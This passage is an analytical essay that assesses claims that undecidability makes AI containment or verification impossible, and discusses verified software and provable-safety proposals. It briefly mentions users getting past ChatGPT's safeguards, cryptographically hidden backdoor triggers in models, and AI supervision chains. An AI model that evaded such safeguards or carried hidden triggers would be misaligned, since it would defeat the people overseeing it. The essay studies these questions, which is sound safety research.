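These methods still cannot handle long chains of thought, because the number of probable texts grows quickly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling a chain, holding it fixed and proving bounds only for the answer that follows. In two reasoning models, they examined chains whose draft code passed the security test. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other, they proved that the final answer would fail the test more than 10% of the time.

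## Does undecidability show that an AI system cannot be proved safe?

Undecidability does not show that an AI system cannot be proved safe. It rules out a single method that decides the safety of every program, but a developer needs a proof about only one program. Several papers nevertheless argue from the halting problem or Rice's theorem that nobody can contain or verify an advanced AI. Their arguments depend on additional premises about how general such an AI must be, how it changes or what counts as safe.

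### From halting to harm

The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It concerns a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human.

1. Suppose "harm" has a precise definition, and some program HarmHumans harms people and finishes in finite time.
2. For any Turing machine *T* and input *I*, write a program that runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans. Running *T* affects nothing outside the computer, so the program harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
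3. An algorithm that could tell, for every program and input, whether the run harms people would therefore solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists.
4. A superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, and its input, the state of the world, can include any program.
5. So no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The first three steps are sound and work like the proof about the forbidden token X. They concern all programs, and step 4 is meant to extend the result to a single machine. If a machine runs the program in its input and does harm once that program finishes, no algorithm can predict for every input whether the machine will do harm.

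*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, rejects step 4. It argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for a reason. A system that can run unpredictable programs may never run one, so the same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), which concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

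Step 5 doesn't follow even if step 4 is true, because being able to run any program is different from being able to take any action. For example, an interpreter might run every program a user types but have no instruction for deleting files. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts, but we can easily prove that none of them will delete a file.

Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such machines by assuming that HarmHumans is one of the operations available to the superintelligence. The assumption is reasonable, since nearly anything powerful enough to be useful can do harm. But software can restrict dangerous operations, for example by carrying one out only when it has a proof that this particular use is harmless.

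Such a guard would refuse some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Their theorem therefore rules out a strategy that makes no mistakes, but not one that only makes the mistake of refusing harmless actions.

For the same reason, the paper's practical conclusion is too strong. It concludes that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a sound verifier can avoid wrong verdicts by answering "unknown" when it cannot decide, although this makes it less useful.

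They also assume that predicting harm requires simulating the program in isolation, but we can prove that the odd-or-even machine halts on every input without simulating it.

### Programs that people have proved correct

Two well-known projects show that formal verification can work for very general inputs. This contradicts part of the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, who consider it useless for superintelligence because they think it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling.

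CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine code. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the machine code does what the source code specifies. The proof covers every C program whose behaviour is well defined, including programs that may never halt. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. The developers could still prove that CompCert's output behaves like its input, because the compiler makes known changes in a fixed series of steps, and each step has its own proof.

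seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification and that, in a suitable configuration, one program can't read or change another's memory without permission. The kernel can run arbitrary programs, which is what step 4 assumes about a superintelligence. It could confine a language model without any proof about the model itself, although the kernel's own proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

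Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to the busy beaver problem, a hard case that has since provided another counterexample. The problem asks how much a Turing machine with a given number of states can do before it halts. In 2021, researchers believed that about 40 remaining five-state machines ran forever but could not yet prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled them all. Its Coq proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and shows that the longest halting run takes 47,176,870 steps. No single algorithm can do this for every number of states, but the five-state case could be settled without one.

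A trained network differs from verified software in ways that matter for proofs:

- **Structure.** The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its programmers can explain what each one is for. A large language model has billions of weights from training, and nobody can do the same for them.
- **Repairs.** When a proof failed, the developers of seL4 could rewrite the code responsible. Changing a few weights of a network can affect its behaviour in places nobody expected.
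- **Specification.** A compiler has an exact definition of a correct translation. There is no comparable definition of a harmless answer.

Verified software is therefore a counterexample to the claim that computability theory forbids such proofs, but it is only weak evidence that anyone can find one for a large network.

### Is safety an input-output property?

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence and conclude that we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox objects that intelligence depends on how a machine runs, not just on its answers. ChatGPT would seem much less intelligent if it gave the same answers but took a year over each one.

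Fox similarly argues that a machine's safety can depend on how it runs as well as on its answer. A machine might write a secret on its tape and erase it before answering, so that anyone watching the tape could read the secret even though the answer doesn't contain it. An autonomous bus might have less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car, so a program that makes the right choice too late is not moral. Fox concludes that it is still open whether an algorithm can decide if a machine is contained or moral.

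Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle these questions, but direct reductions can. For containment, we build a new machine that simulates *M* using a code in which the secret can't appear, then writes the secret if *M* halts. This new machine is contained exactly when *M* runs forever, so no algorithm can decide containment for every machine.

A time limit that grows with the input doesn't necessarily help either. If the limit is long enough, a machine can simulate *M* for *n* steps on an input of length *n*, then act badly if *M* has halted and well otherwise. This machine always acts well exactly when *M* never halts.

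A fixed time limit makes the question decidable, provided a computer can check whether each choice is acceptable. A Turing machine that must choose within *k* steps can read at most *k* cells of its input, so only finitely many cases matter. With two symbols there are up to $2^k$ cases, far too many to check one by one for a realistic *k*.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge, a computable function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems that satisfy it by design instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards.

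In this design, the judge checks each output, and the software replaces any rejected output with a preset one that the judge accepts. The model must halt to produce an output, so a step counter guarantees that it halts by forcing it into a final state.

This construction provably works, given the judge. If releasing nothing also counts as acceptable, it works even when the model isn't guaranteed to halt, because a model that runs forever never releases a bad output.

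Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a maximum length. In their example, a network reads *L* bits, so there are only $2^L$ inputs to check. The claim is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. A machine that simulates *M* for *n* steps on an input of length *n* always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every *M* whether the simulating machine ever acts badly.

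The paper also proposes giving the AI an objective in which the penalty for running grows until it outweighs any reward. This makes stopping the best choice for a system that pursues the objective, but unlike a step counter, it doesn't force the system to stop. Whether a trained system pursues its objective is the problem the paper sets out to solve.

They also discuss the objection that real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. They reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which needs a still larger one to check it. That is a good argument against exhaustive search, but it doesn't apply to proofs. An ordinary computer can check CompCert's correctness proof, for example.

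#### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) replied to Melo and colleagues. AGI here means a system that is Turing complete and can modify itself without restriction. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which shows that undecidability can persist when everything is finite.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a network of points joined by links. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure.

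The proof again describes a Turing machine's run. For any machine *M*, we can write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of the run: the steps are in order, the first step has the right tape and state, each later step follows from the one before, and *M* halts at some step. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when *M* halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when *M* runs forever. An algorithm that could list every statement true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

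Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations. An algorithm can decide whether a system is safe on one given configuration, but not whether it is safe on all of them. A system that modifies itself might end up running on any of these configurations, so checking one does not establish that the system is safe.

The theorem applies only if the configurations have no maximum size. If the safety claim covers only hardware up to a certain size, there are finitely many configurations, and a computer could in principle check them all. Even without a maximum, the theorem rules out only a general method for deciding such claims. Some individual claims can still be proved for every size. For example, a short proof shows that every finite queue of people has a last person.

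For a single finite system, Gumbau Mezquita argues from worst-case complexity. Some safety questions are PSPACE-hard, so if P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier can be always right, always able to answer and always fast. This is correct, but in practice verifiers sometimes answer "unknown" instead of settling every case. Gumbau Mezquita also infers that some of these questions take exponential time. That doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial time.

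### Systems that modify themselves

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns an AI that rewrites its own program, using a fixed algorithm to turn each version into the next. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the current and next versions are both safe or both unsafe, as opposed to one of each. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property instead of to safety itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that permanent safety can be certified only once a system has stopped changing what it computes.

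The theorem is correct, but this conclusion is wrong. Suppose programs answer prompts with whole numbers, and each modification adds 2 to all of a program's answers. Call a program safe if it answers every prompt and never answers 3. A program that always answers 1 is safe now but unsafe after one modification. A program that never answers is unsafe and remains so. These two examples meet the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict the effect of the next modification for every program.

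Suppose the first version of a program always answers 0, the next always answers 2, the one after that always answers 4, and so on. The program never stops changing, but it is provably safe forever because every version gives only even answers. Evenness is an inductive invariant here, applied to versions of a program instead of states of a run.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers using a second AI to supervise the first, but argues that an adequate supervisor must itself be an AGI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor that observes only finitely many inputs can miss bad behaviour on the others.

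This is a serious problem for supervision by testing, but a supervisor can also read the program and check a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. The proof checker can be far simpler than the system the proof is about, so the chain of supervisors can end with a small program whose code people can verify by hand.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option too, and objects that an AI that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This limits the AI, perhaps severely, but doesn't make a provably safe AI impossible. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

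### The case for provable safety

Melo and colleagues think undecidability supports the proposal in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only with a proof that it is safe. Even a very intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. We therefore need to trust only the checker and the axioms, not the AI that wrote the proof.

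One proposal is to use AI to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and the hardware simply won't run code that the AI can't find a proof for.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. Their plan is therefore to replace today's language models for important tasks rather than prove them safe.

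In 2023, the main bottleneck was writing verified code and its proofs, which had taken "gargantuan effort" for seL4. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs. For example, OpenAI has produced a Lean version of its proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic space. If this progress carries over to software, the remaining difficulty will be deciding what to prove.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the problem into three parts:

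- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

They consider testing insufficient, especially if someone is trying to make the system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so well that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic code.

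Tests also give weaker guarantees than they seem to. A self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without trouble, so doing so is weaker evidence of a lower failure rate than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. The result may also stop applying once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

#### Harder obstacles than decidability

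Undecidability affects only the verifier. Critics of provable safety can grant that the verifier works and still object to the other two parts. The impossibility arguments tend to leave out the difficulty of specifying what counts as safe. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a precise definition of harm, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge, which they acknowledge would be the main difficulty in practice.

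Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety. It should be possible to prove that such a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. But people want to know that nothing it makes could start an epidemic. Proving that would require a model of how every possible sequence behaves in the human body, which biologists don't have.

Text is harder still, because its effects depend on the reader. The same explanation of a poison can help a doctor or a murderer. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm, and how likely harm must be before it matters.

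Amer and colleagues add that a policy can be perfectly enforced and still be wrong. Blocking a text may withhold a warning someone needs or evidence that the policy is flawed.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise and that specifications often miss part of what people intended. They suggest using several specifications at once and world models that overestimate the possible effects of an action. Overestimating the effects makes the guarantee more reliable but less useful, because under a sufficiently cautious model almost no action can be proved safe.

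The case for provable safety is strongest when the specification is short. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Proving that a computer meets this requirement would prevent many attacks, including attacks by an AI that nobody has proved safe, and the proof wouldn't depend on a definition of harm.
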